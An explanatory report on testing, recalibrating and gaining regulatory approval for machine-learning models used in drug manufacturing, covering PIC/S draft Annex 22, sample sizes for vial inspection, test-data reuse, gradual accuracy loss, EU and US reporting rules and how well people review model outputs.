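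The plan should instead require the whole confidence interval for the offset to lie inside the limits. Drug companies already use this kind of test to show that a product delivers its drug to the body as a reference product does. The usual rule is that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' exposures must lie between 0.80 and 1.25 (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026, *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*).

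The invented plant tests twelve new blends with drug contents from 95% to 105%. Version 1.1 reads 0.2 points high on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the 90% interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7 and the version passes. It would have failed on the three blends, with an interval from −0.2 to 3.2. With a stricter limit of 0.5 points, the plant would need about 45 blends to give a sound version the same chance of passing.

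In clause 4.1, on the choice of measures, PIC/S gives examples that suit models that sort units into classes, such as sensitivity (the share of defects the model detects) and specificity (the share of good units it accepts). ISPE (2025) wants the examples removed because models that estimate a quantity need other measures, such as root mean square error. The lack of examples for these models matters little in practice, since the draft lets companies choose any suitable measure.

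Under clause 4.3, which is more contentious, the criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. Pharmaceutical Online points out that, for vial inspection, the company therefore needs to measure how well the people who do the job today perform. ISPE objects that a model may change the process so much that a direct comparison becomes impossible. The blend model is close to such a case, because a laboratory assay is more accurate on any one sample but the sensor takes 2,880 readings a day.

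PIC/S doesn't say whether a recalibrated model counts as replacing the original manual process or the model's previous version. If it is the manual process, a new version could be much worse than the previous one and still qualify. If it is the previous version, small losses can add up over successive recalibrations.

### How many defective units a test needs

Suppose the plant that changed its glass supplier wants to show that its retrained inspection network detects at least 99% of cracked vials. A network that detects exactly 99% has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of catching all the cracks in a test of n cracked vials. The plant wants that probability to be no more than 5%:

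0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To support a claim of 99% detection with 95% confidence, the recalibrated network must catch every one of 299 cracked vials. A network that detects 99% or fewer of cracked vials would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

This rule often rejects good networks. One that detects 99.5% of cracks would fail about three times in four, and one that detects 99.9% would fail about one time in four. The plant can allow one miss if it tests 473 cracked vials, or two if it tests 628. With 628, the 99.9% network passes about 97% of the time. But the plant has to choose the number of vials in advance. If it tests 299, sees one miss and then tests 174 more, a network that detects 99% of cracks passes about 7.6% of the time.

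Clause 5.2 applies to subgroups as well as to the whole test set. Testing five kinds of defect in two kinds of glass would take 299 defective vials for each of the ten combinations, or 2,990 in total. The draft ties the effort to risk, so a plant might justify a lower target for cosmetic scratches. Detecting all of 59 scratched vials would show 95% detection. Under clause 5.1, the test data should also cover all common and rare variations across the "full sample space". ISPE worries that inspectors could take this phrase to mean that plants must test every possible input, which is often not feasible.

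Finding enough cracked vials is also difficult. If 5 in every 10,000 are cracked, the plant would have to examine about 600,000 to find 299. Staff can crack vials on purpose, but those cracks may not look like the ones that occur in production. Computer-generated images are a poor substitute, and under clause 5.6 a company that uses them should fully justify doing so.

The test also depends on the labels, which clause 5.3 says the company should verify to "a very high degree of correctness", for example by having several experts check them independently. One sound vial mislabelled as cracked would make a perfect network fail the no-miss rule. The opposite mistake is worse, because a network that overlooks the same hairline cracks as the inspectors will get a perfect score. A leak test could find some of these cracks, because it doesn't rely on anyone seeing them.

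### Why recalibration uses up test data

Version 1.1 subtracts the average of ten differences from every estimate. Its average error on those ten samples is therefore exactly zero, whatever the true offset, so they can't be used to test it.

Clause 6 of the draft is meant to keep test data separate from training data. Companies can collect test data after training has finished, or set them aside before it starts, in a store that the model's builders have never been able to open. The separation also applies to physical objects, so staff shouldn't photograph a training vial again and use it as a test vial. People who have seen the test data should not help train the model. If a company is too small for that, they may train it only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen the data. ISPE accepts the principle but says the detailed instructions may be very difficult to follow.

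These rules work well for a model that a company tests once, but less well when it tests several versions on the same data. Suppose the same data scientist builds several versions of the inspection network and learns that version 2 missed three cracks near the neck of the vial. They add neck cracks to the training images, and version 3 catches those three, whether or not it is better in general. The test results have shaped the model even though the data scientist never opened the test set. Under clause 6.3, companies should record how often they have used each set of test data, but PIC/S sets no maximum.

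*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates how reusing test cases can mislead. In its scenario, a team compares 50 candidate models on the same 200 test cases and reports the best model's score, 92%. On 200 unused cases, that model scores only 86%. Luck alone could explain the gap, because with a true accuracy of 86%, a score on 200 cases has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the best of 50 independent scores will on average be about 5.5 points too high.

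A model can also get worse while its test results improve. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA simulated a developer who submitted 50 changes to a model that was already as good as possible. The developer used each verdict to look for changes that suited the 100 test cases. When the researchers tested every change at the ordinary 10% error level, they approved at least one inferior version in 75% of runs. The simulated developer was trying to exploit the test, which an honest data scientist wouldn't do.

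Other evidence suggests that ordinary reuse of a test set does less harm. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reviews work in which researchers built new test sets for two well-known image collections after years of reuse. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other, but mostly because the new images differed from the old ones. Those collections have at least 10,000 test images each, so they are harder to overfit than a test set of a few hundred vials. A plant that replaces its test set therefore needs to run both the old and new versions of the model on the new set to tell whether a change in accuracy comes from the model or the test.

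### Ways to keep a test honest

The safest method is to freeze the new version before collecting the test samples. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a method for software that updates itself, and the method's guarantee holds only if developers work in this order. This order is practical for the blend plant because it needs only twelve new blends per version. After the test, the plant can add those blends to the training set for the next version.

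An inspection plant can't easily produce 299 new cracked vials for every test, but it can limit what the data scientist learns from the old ones. In the 2022 study, Feng and colleagues suggest reporting only whether a version passed and dividing a fixed error budget among the tests. Each result can influence the next version, so 15 versions create 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible tests. Splitting a 10% budget equally leaves about 0.0003% for each.

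Splitting the budget equally is too strict for most purposes. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly useful changes, the equal split led to only two approvals in 15 attempts. Methods that passed an approved version's share of the budget on to later tests raised this to between 4.5 and 5.5. The best of these methods also accounted for the similarity between successive versions.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tried a similar approach over 200 rounds of updates to a model that classified forest cover, reusing one set of 2,000 test cases throughout. When they adopted the candidate with the best score in each round, nearly one in five of the adopted changes (75 across 30 runs) brought no real improvement. When they used pass-or-fail feedback and an error budget, they adopted no such changes. The final models were almost equally accurate,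 so the false improvements did little lasting harm. A drug plant can tolerate fewer of them, because each version of the model determines which units the plant sells.

Their test for comparing two versions would also suit a vial plant. It counts only the cases on which the versions disagree. If the new network is right on 15 of 20 such vials and the old one on 5, the probability of a result at least this good by chance is

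P(15 or more heads in 20 coin tosses) ≈ 0.02

Restricting feedback makes failures harder to diagnose, because a data scientist who learns only that a version failed has to find the reason in other data. The quality unit can still see everything, including the separate results for each kind of defect, but it has good reason not to share these with the data scientist. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), when developers get feedback on many criteria, the test set may have to grow with the square root of the number of versions rather than with the logarithm, which is much smaller.

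None of this keeps an old test set representative, so a recalibration prompted by a new material always needs some new test units.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the first inspection network detects 99.0% of cracked vials, and the plant accepts any new version that is no more than 0.2 percentage points worse than the last. After ten approvals, detection could be down to

99.0 − 10 × 0.2 = 97.0%

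The plant would then miss three cracked vials in a hundred instead of one, even though every version met the rule. Comparing each version with the previous one would probably not reveal the decline. If the plant tested the two versions on separate vials, it would need more than 30,000 cracked vials for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 600 for a fall of 2 points.

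Each version needs to be compared with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version. If no version may be more than 0.5 percentage points below the original 99.0%, a third successive loss of 0.2 points breaks the limit, because it brings the total loss to 0.6 points. Keeping the same absolute limit for every version has a similar effect. For example, if every version must catch all 299 cracks in a test, a network that detects 97% of cracks has only about one chance in 9,000 of passing.

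The baseline for the blend model should be version 1.0's typical error when it was new, which was 1 point. Version 1.0 now reads 1.5 points high, so its current performance would be too easy to beat.

The same problem arises in trials that only have to show that a new drug isn't much worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the comparator for the next, effectiveness can gradually decline, which medical researchers call "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this process for diagnostic software. They counted a new version as acceptable if its sensitivity or specificity was higher than the reference version's and neither was more than 5 points lower.

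In one scenario, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measures alternated. In another, the versions improved for fifteen rounds, then declined and improved in turn, ten rounds at a time. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version:

| Approval policy | Gradual decline (%) | Improvement, then ups and downs (%) |
|---|---|---|
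| Keep the first version | 78.8 | 69.7 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8 | 79.9 |

Comparing only with the previous version led to a loss of about 7 points in the first scenario. Comparing only with the first version failed in the second scenario because, once the software had improved, a version much worse than the improved one could still beat the original. The last policy did well in both scenarios, and its error budget kept the expected number of bad approvals in any fifteen rounds to 0.2. A plant should therefore compare a candidate with both the original and the best version it has approved.

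The stricter policy has drawbacks. When the simulated developer retrained on a growing set of data, sensitivity under this policy averaged 82.5% over the whole period, compared with 92.2% when every version was accepted, although both ended above 95%. When the ranking of the versions kept changing over time, sensitivity under the policy ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the version that never changed. A plant that switches between suppliers could face the same problem. The software in the table's two scenarios also received at least 200 new labelled cases per round, far more than the blend plant's ten or twenty a week. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

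Later work deals with the risk that builds up over many tests. If ten bad versions each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In *Lifetime-valid decisions*, Sun and colleagues limit this by giving later versions ever smaller shares of one error budget. They freeze each version, test it on newly simulated data and compare it with a reference that never changes. Leaving aside a small reserve for the reference, version r gets

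share = total budget × 6 / (π²r²)

The researchers tested their method on software that decides whether two drug products are equivalent. The target rate for false claims was 5%. The rate reached 9.8% when they accepted every update but never exceeded 4.5% with their method.

If the vial plant used these shares with a total budget of 5%, the first version would have to detect 348 cracked vials without a miss, the second 486 and the tenth 806. Cracked vials are harder to obtain than simulated data. The plant could instead plan for no more than ten versions and give each an equal share of the budget, so that every version would be tested on 528 cracked vials.

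### When the model should leave a decision to someone else

A model used in changing conditions may sometimes need to withhold a prediction. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, studied approval software that could abstain from a prediction, with a fixed penalty for each abstention. If the data shift no faster than an assumed limit, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a set margin. In simulations, the software abstained more when drops in performance were common.

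PIC/S has a similar option in clause 9.2. If a model's confidence in a result is very low, the company should consider having the model report "undecided". For example, an inspection network might accept vials with less than a 5% probability of a defect, reject those above 60% and send the rest to a person.

The approver then needs to know how many vials the network left undecided as well as how many it got wrong. Suppose it leaves 30 of the 299 cracked vials undecided and catches the other 269. It has missed none, but the result doesn't show whether a person would catch the 30, which are probably the hardest. A network could therefore make no errors and still be of little use if it left every difficult vial undecided.

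Retraining can also change the probabilities. A vial that scored 4% under the old network might score 8% under the new one, so the old thresholds could send far more or far fewer vials to people. The data scientist should set new thresholds on development data before the test, because adjusting them afterwards would be another way of fitting the model to the test set.

The blend model doesn't produce a confidence score, but the plant can use T² and Q instead, much as Merck and Vertex do. ISPE wants clause 9.1, which covers recording confidence scores, to apply only to classification.

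### Checking what drives the decisions

A model can pass a large test for the wrong reason. Suppose staff marked every vial they cracked with a small ink dot, and the dots appear in both the training and the test images. The model could find all 299 cracked vials by looking for dots. A heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the decision, would probably reveal this, but the test score would not. Clause 8.1 of the draft has companies record the features that influenced the model's decisions when they test critical models, and under clause 8.2 someone reviews those features before approving the results.

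For models that work with numbers, one technique PIC/S mentions is SHAP, which divides the difference between one estimate and the average estimate among the inputs. In a model that simply adds up its inputs, and if each wavelength is treated separately, the SHAP value of wavelength j is

bⱼ × (xⱼ − average xⱼ)

If b is 20, the absorption is 0.50 and the average absorption is 0.48, that wavelength adds 0.4 points to the estimate.

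The draft calls for a review of the tested model, not a comparison with the last version, but a comparison is also useful after a refit. The process expert would expect wavelengths where the new filler absorbs to contribute less than before, with little change elsewhere. The syringe-moulding line that Müller and colleagues describe also used SHAP values.

The comparison can miss important changes, though. Version 1.1 differs from 1.0 only in b₀, which isn't attached to any wavelength, so every SHAP value stays the same even though every estimate falls by 1.5 points. The comparison also can't reveal a fault that both versions share, such as relying on the ink dots.

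Comparing contributions can also raise false alarms. If the data scientist recalculates the average absorption from blends with the new filler and gets 0.51, the contribution in the example changes from 0.4 to −0.2 points without any change to the model. Absorptions at neighbouring wavelengths also rise and fall together, so a refit might change two b's from 20 and 0 to 10 and 10. This hardly affects the estimates, but it halves one contribution and creates another. Reviewers can reduce this effect by adding up the contributions across a band of wavelengths. Even then, they should treat a difference as a reason to investigate and use the test results to judge accuracy.

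### Running the new version without effect

Before release, the plant can feed live data to both versions while only the old one controls the line. During the five days of testing, version 1.1 receives the same 14,400 spectra as version 1.0, and the software stores its estimates. Each estimate should be exactly 1.5 points lower than version 1.0's estimate for the same spectrum. Any other difference indicates a mistake in the software or the installation that the twelve test blends might not reveal.

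Parallel running also shows which decisions would change. Under the temporary limit, the plant rejects any blend that version 1.0 reads below 97.2, which corresponds to 95.7 on version 1.1. The plant would therefore throw away a blend that version 1.1 reads as 95.3 now, but keep it after release. The laboratory can test some of these blends first, which is a better use of its time than testing blends that pass under both versions.

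When the two versions of the vial network run in parallel, people can examine every vial on which the versions disagree. But this won't reveal cracks that both versions miss, so parallel running can't replace the test on 299 cracked vials. It also can't show how operators will respond to the new version, because they don't see its output during the run.

The plant should decide in advance how long the parallel run will last. If staff check the results every day and stop as soon as the difference looks significant, they will often mistake chance variation for a real difference. Sun and colleagues tested software that decides whether to launch new features in a shopping app, and found that a proposed update that checked the data daily would have raised the rate of false launches to 17%, against a target of 5%. Staff who want to stop early need a method designed for repeated checks, such as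 the one in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), which ends a comparison between an old and a new model once the difference is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

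## Which recalibrations a medicines regulator must approve

A recalibrated model that passes all of the company's own tests may still need a medicines regulator's approval before it can be used. This depends largely on how the company described the model when it applied to sell the medicine. If the application sets limits on the model's error, the company can approve most recalibrations itself. If it lists the model's parameters as binding, changing even one of them changes what the regulator approved.

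### What the regulator approved

The application includes a dossier that describes the medicine, how the company makes it, and the tests and limits that control its quality. Some of these details bind the company after approval. The plant also has many procedures and records that are not in the dossier, and the company can change those through its own change control. Inspectors can read these documents later and may examine changes that needed no approval.

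It is often unclear which details in a dossier are binding. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and industry write common guidelines, addressed this in its guideline Q12, which the FDA published in 2021. Q12 defines established conditions as the legally binding information that is necessary to assure product quality. A company that changes an established condition has to tell the regulator, and the reporting category determines when:

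| Possible effect on quality | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Prior approval supplement: wait for approval | Type II variation: wait for approval |
| Moderate | Supplement, usually with a 30-day wait | Type IB variation: wait 30 days for any objection |
| Small | Annual report after the change | Type IA variation: notify afterwards, usually within a year |

The FDA aims to decide on most prior approval supplements for manufacturing changes within four months. In the EU, the standard assessment of a type II variation takes 60 days, not counting the time the company spends answering questions.

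An established condition can specify what a method must achieve instead of how it works. O'Connor, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to models in *An examination of process models and model risk frameworks for pharmaceutical manufacturing*. They suggest that a company could specify limits on a model's prediction error and bias and leave the parameters free to change. They work for the FDA and European agencies but wrote in a personal capacity.

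In the worked example, whose figures are all invented, the recalibration changes b₀ from 12.4 to 10.9. If the dossier lists the b's as established conditions, the plant has to report version 1.1 to the regulator. The dossier could instead require a typical error of no more than 1.3 points for drug contents from 90% to 110%. Version 1.1 would still meet that condition, because its typical error was about 1 point on its twelve test blends. A fixed limit also stops small losses of accuracy from adding up over many versions.

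### Agreeing on a change in advance

Q12 also lets a company settle the reporting category before it needs to make a change. The company submits a change management protocol, which describes the future change, the tests it will run, the limits the results must meet and how it will report the change. If the regulator approves the protocol and the test results later meet the limits, the company can use the lower reporting category that the regulator agreed to. The FDA calls these plans comparability protocols.

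The invented plant could write one for new filler suppliers. The plant would promise to test each recalibrated version on at least twelve new blends and to release it only if the 90% confidence interval for the remaining offset lay within 1 point of zero. In return, it would ask to include the change in its next annual report. Version 1.1, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.7, would qualify.

Reviewing the protocol may take the regulator as long as reviewing a single change, but the plant can wait while its model is still accurate. Without a protocol, the plant may have to wait when the model already needs correcting. The plant released version 1.1 on day 7, and its temporary limit was due to expire on day 14. If the correction had required a 30-day wait, the plant would have had to extend the limit or switch to laboratory testing.

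The main weakness of a protocol is that it covers only the changes the company foresaw. One written for new fillers wouldn't cover a new spectrometer. If a version of the model misses one of the limits, the company has to improve it or apply for approval in the ordinary way.

### From model impact to model risk

Regulators also consider how much the medicine's quality depends on the model. In 2011, an ICH working group ranked models by their impact. According to O'Connor and colleagues, models used to develop a process rank as low impact. Models that monitor a process usually rank as medium impact, because other checks, such as laboratory tests on the finished product, also protect quality. Models whose predictions of quality are used to release the product generally rank as high impact.

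O'Connor and colleagues call this approach one-dimensional because it considers only the model's influence on decisions about quality. They compare it with an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for medical devices, which defines model risk as a combination of model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model contributes to a decision relative to other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision could be.

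The difference matters for models like the one in the worked example. O'Connor and colleagues imagine two near-infrared models that monitor powder blends, one for a high-dose drug that is easy to distribute evenly through the tablets and one for a low-dose drug that isn't. Both models have the same influence, but an error in the second is more likely to give patients the wrong dose, so the first might be low risk and the second medium risk.

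The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) uses the same two factors. (It is separate from the draft on checks during production, which the agency issued in the same month.) In the FDA's example, an AI system examines images of every vial to check how full it is. The consequence is high because an underfilled vial could lead to a medication error. But the company also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and its overall risk is medium. If the company stopped measuring the sample, both the model's influence and its risk would rise.

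One of O'Connor and colleagues' hypothetical case studies concerns a bioreactor in which living cells make a protein. Software chooses among five machine learning models to predict the protein's concentration a day ahead, so that operators can act before a batch goes wrong. The influence is medium because a prediction can prompt operators to intervene. O'Connor and colleagues rate the consequence as low because laboratory measurements confirm the predictions and later checks would detect bad product. The overall risk is low to medium.

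The FDA might rate this case differently. In its 2025 draft, the FDA tells companies to judge the consequence of a wrong decision without considering how they use the model. Under that rule, the laboratory measurements would reduce the bioreactor model's influence but not the consequence of a wrong decision. This seems the better approach, since a company that counts the same laboratory test in both ratings may underestimate the risk.

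The case study also ranks changes to the model. Retraining it on data from more production runs might be a minor change, even though its parameters change. Loosening the limit on its error or adding inputs might be moderate. The same kind of change can rank higher when the model carries more risk. For example, changing the acceptance criteria for validation might be major for a near-infrared model used to release tablets without the usual laboratory test. But O'Connor and colleagues say their paper doesn't cover when to notify regulators, so these ranks don't necessarily correspond to the legal reporting categories.

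### The near-infrared precedent

Near-infrared methods have the most developed rules on recalibration because companies have had to update these methods so often. Under the EU's 2014 near-infrared guideline, the company defines the scope of its method in the dossier. Changes within that scope fall under GMP only, while those outside it require a variation. The company can therefore recalibrate as often as necessary, as long as the method still does what the dossier describes.

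The FDA's 2021 near-infrared guidance ranks changes by their effect on the method's performance and on product quality. O'Connor and colleagues apply the same two factors to process models in general.

Vertex's experience with Trikafta suggests that these rules can work without long delays. When it updated the drug's near-infrared models, the company only had to notify regulators afterward. One update added samples and changed the range of wavelengths, and another followed a move to a different manufacturer. However, Vertex's feeders gave a separate estimate of the blend's composition, and a company that relied on the near-infrared model alone might have to wait for approval.

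### EMA's maintenance protocol

*Preliminary QIG Considerations regarding Pharmaceutical Process Models*, from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), proposes extending the scope rule to other models. The agency's Quality Innovation Group (QIG) published the text for comment in February 2024. It covers both machine learning models and models based on physical equations.

EMA would classify a model that predicts blend uniformity as medium risk if the company also uses sensors on the line and tests the finished product before release. A model would be high risk if it supported real-time release testing or served as the main evidence of quality. For medium- and high-risk models, the dossier should define a scope that includes:

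- the model's intended use and type
- the acceptance criteria for its performance
- its validity domain, meaning the conditions in which the company has shown that it performs well enough
- the reference method, if there is one.

High-risk models also need a full validation report. The company can generally keep algorithms and code at the plant. For a low-risk model, a general description is enough.

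The EMA text also calls for a model maintenance protocol in the dossier of any medium- or high-risk model. In it, the company lists the updates it expects to make, assesses how critical each one is, and states which it can manage itself and which require a variation. The company also specifies what will trigger an update (such as an alarm or a fixed number of operating hours), what limits the new version must meet, and what staff will do if it fails to meet them. If the company departs from the approved protocol, it has to notify the regulator, and regulatory action follows.

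The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), a trade body for research-based drug companies, objected to the amount of detail. In its *Submission of comments on 'Preliminary QIG Considerations regarding Pharmaceutical Process Models'*, EFPIA argues that companies should keep these protocols in their own quality systems. Once an internal procedure is in the dossier, improving it may require a variation. For instance, the invented plant might have to apply for permission to test twenty samples a week instead of ten. EFPIA says this has already slowed the adoption of near-infrared methods, though it gives no figures. It also asks whether the maintenance protocol is just the existing change management protocol under a new name and, if so, why companies need another document.

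EFPIA is right that a regulator doesn't need to approve every procedure. The acceptance limits protect patients, so the regulator could approve those and leave the sampling schedule to inspectors. But EFPIA goes too far when it argues that a model is inherently low risk if the company tests the finished product. Suppose a faulty model passes half an hour of blend at 94%. The invented line would press that blend into 50,000 of the batch's roughly 3.6 million tablets. If the laboratory tested 30 tablets chosen at random from the batch, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of those 50,000.

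ISPE (2024) was more favourable to the maintenance protocol and expected it to help in most cases, but wanted it to be optional because companies can't foresee every use of a model. It also wanted EMA to keep the ICH term "model impact", which the industry already uses, until EMA had explained how "model risk" relates to it. ISPE saw no need for companies to justify their choice of model if they could show that the model performs well.

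ISPE also worried that inspectors might object to a model updated within its approved scope because it no longer matches the dossier. This could happen to the invented plant if its dossier gave version 1.0's parameters as background information. The plant could reduce the risk by stating in the dossier that only the performance limits are binding. ISPE asked EMA to make more use of Q12, which would help with this problem.

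### What the FDA's 2025 draft adds

In its January 2025 draft, the FDA asks for less detail in the dossier than EMA does. Companies would keep their full maintenance plans in the plant's quality system, available for review, and put only a summary in the application for any model specific to a product or process. The plans would set out how the company measures the model's performance, how often it checks, and what triggers a retest. EFPIA wants a similar arrangement in Europe.

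When a model changes, the company would evaluate the change through its own change management system. Depending on the extent of the change, the company might have to repeat some of the work that first showed the model was fit for its purpose, including retraining and retesting. It could also use Q12's tools to propose which parts of the model should be established conditions and to agree with the FDA in advance which changes it could make without a prior submission.

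The draft is less clear about ordinary recalibrations. The FDA writes that a company should report a change under existing rules if it affects the model's performance. Read literally, this covers every useful recalibration, since recalibration is meant to make the model more accurate. But if the FDA means performance against the approved limits, the plant may have nothing to report, because version 1.1 only restores the accuracy that version 1.0 had when it was new. The final guidance should settle this, ideally with an example of a recalibration that needs no report. The difference may be small for low-risk changes, which the plant could list in its annual report.

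The guidance was still a draft at the end of June 2026, according to the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The FDA's drug centre also included new guidance on AI and machine learning in drug manufacturing in its 2026 plans, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs staff.

Leadership changes at the FDA make the timing harder to predict. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer had left. The acting commissioner said that AI was still a top priority. The article is mainly about the FDA's own use of AI, so it is weak evidence about the guidance.

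### How medical devices compare

Medical device makers have a more direct way to get approval for future model changes. Since December 2022, US law has allowed them to include a predetermined change control plan in a marketing submission. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

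A drug company's change management protocol works similarly, but it usually lowers the reporting category instead of removing the report. In an AI-enabled device, the model is part of the product, while in a drug plant it is one of several controls on the product. The FDA's 2025 draft refers to its guidance on device plans only in a footnote about terminology. Drug makers therefore can't assume that a device plan would cover a model on a production line, and should use Q12's tools instead.

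### Placing three changes to the blend model

Suppose the invented plant sells its tablets in the EU and the United States, and its laboratory tests finished tablets before release. EMA would probably classify the blend model as medium risk. The dossier describes a linear model with a typical error of no more than 1.3 points for drug contents from 90% to 110%, and the parameters aren't binding. The plant's regulatory staff consider three changes. The categories below are informed guesses because neither agency has published a list that covers all three.

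| Change | Likely EU category | Likely US category |
|---|---|---|
| Offset correction: b₀ falls by 1.5 | GMP only | Annual report, or no report |
| Refit with the second supplier's filler: every b may change | GMP only, if the filler is within the validity domain | Annual report |
| New algorithm: a neural network replaces the linear model | Type IB or type II variation | Supplement with a 30-day wait, or prior approval |

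Whether the offset correction needs approval depends on how the company wrote the model's scope in the dossier. The plant's internal description of version 1.0 covered only the first supplier's filler. If the company copied that description into the dossier, version 1.1 is outside the approved scope and needs a variation, even though only one number has changed. If the dossier instead defines the validity domain by drug content and filler grain size, and the new filler is within the grain-size range, the plant can release version 1.1 under GMP alone. In the United States, the main doubt is whether restoring lost accuracy counts as affecting performance.

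The refit alters far more parameters than the offset correction, but both may fall into the same category under the EU's scope rule, because the model's type and limits stay the same and the number of changed parameters doesn't matter. There is some support for a low category in the United States too, where O'Connor and colleagues suggest in another case study that refitting a parameter after a change of supplier might be minor. However, that case involves a model of how powder mixes, with a near-infrared sensor as a separate check. The blend model is itself the near-infrared check, so the FDA might be stricter. If the data scientist also changed the range of wavelengths, the plant would have more reason to expect a supplement, although Vertex made a similar change with only a notification afterwards.

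The new algorithm is the clearest case in the EU, because the scope that EMA describes includes the type of model. The plant would need a variation even if the neural network were more accurate, but EMA doesn't say which type of variation. Under EU law, a variation that isn't otherwise classified is type IB by default, but one that could significantly affect quality is type II. For the United States, O'Connor and colleagues treat a change in the bioreactor model's structure as moderate, which suggests a supplement with a 30-day wait. A plant that also wanted to loosen the 1.3-point limit would probably need prior approval.

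All three categories could rise if the plant stopped testing finished tablets and released them based on the blend model. The model would then be high risk, and an error would be much more likely to reach patients. Models that combine physical equations with machine learning are even harder to categorise. According to *Bridging data and theory*, a review of such models in drug crystallisation, standard frameworks for updating and retraining them are still emerging, and regulators mostly decide case by case.

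The temporary limit of 97.2 is stricter than the approved limit of 95, so it probably needs no approval, and the plant could use it while a regulator considers a correction. The plant can also consult the regulators before it files anything. Both agencies encourage companies to discuss new AI models early, the FDA through its Emerging Technology Program and EMA through meetings with its Quality Innovation Group. These discussions are unlikely to produce an answer within a week, so the company should raise the question of recalibration when it first applies to use the model.

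## How well people review model changes

The quality unit decides whether a recalibrated model goes onto the line, even when a regulator must also agree. Its staff therefore need to notice when a new version is wrong, but researchers have hardly measured how often they do. Most experiments test how well people review single outputs, such as a model's result for one vial or one X-ray, rather than new versions of a model.

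A vial inspector makes a decision about every ten seconds, while a quality reviewer may approve a few model versions a year and spend days on each. The reviewer is therefore probably less affected by tiredness and more affected by lack of practice. Reviewers should share inspectors' other weaknesses, because both start with a plausible answer and have to decide how hard to look for a reason to reject it.

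### Judging a whole model

In the closest experiment, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold animal-recognition models. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers, and heat maps of the parts of each photograph that influenced those answers. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

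One model had learned to rely on the background instead of the animal. Most testers noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but they didn't firmly reject the model. Its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. The testers more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, judging it mainly by its wrong answers.

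A heat map would reveal that an inspection network was identifying cracked vials by their ink dots, but a quality reviewer who also saw 299 correct answers might approve the network anyway. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), participants judged a model fit for use even though they knew it was biased. A company should therefore decide before the test which heat-map findings mean rejection.

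Neither study involved a real release decision in a drug plant, where the reviewer also has a test report and limits the company set in advance. The results are a good reason to rely on those limits, but they can't show how often a quality unit would approve a bad recalibration.

### How well people inspect vials

Drug makers have more experience measuring how well inspectors find particles and damage in injectable medicines. Sadeghipour and Bugmann (2007), in *The reliability of operators when visually inspecting parenteral drugs*, tested 11 inspectors at a Geneva hospital pharmacy. Each kit held 100 containers, ten of which contained particles 0.1 to 0.5 millimetres across. The inspectors found 65% of the contaminated containers on average, though individual results ranged from 30% to 100%, and they rejected 7% of the good ones. Only four of the 11 passed both rounds, which required finding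 80% of the contaminated containers. In a similar test, five experts from a drug company found 62% of defective syringes, but their results varied much less.

In a newer test, reported in *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* (Jambon, Forat and colleagues, 2024), three trained technicians inspected 16 vials, ten of them defective, both by hand and with a machine that spun the vials for them. They made no mistakes, but the glass particles were at least 0.22 millimetres across. According to Fierce Pharma's *Particle detection pits man against machine*, an inspector has almost no chance of seeing a 0.05-millimetre particle in a small vial, a 40% chance at 0.1 millimetres and a better than 95% chance at 0.2. The test also included only 30 inspections of defective vials per method, too few to rule out a true detection rate of about 90% for either.

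Clause 4.3 of draft Annex 22 sets a low standard for a model that replaces a person who finds 62% of defects, so the plant should choose a higher one. A plant also can't assume that a trained inspector will make up for a weak model.

### What people do with a model's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. IFPMA lists it among the hazards of AI in drug manufacturing and warns that human oversight may erode. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and people's accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

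*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes the most relevant factory experiment, which took place at Siemens in 2021. Forty-eight workers each judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Every worker saw a quality score from an AI system, and some also saw a heat map of suspected defects.

| Who judged the boards | Defects found (%) | Wrong AI predictions overruled (%) | Correct AI predictions followed (%) |
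|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score only | 82.0 | 86.4 | 93.5 |
| Workers with the score and heat map | 93.0 | 96.9 | 98.6 |
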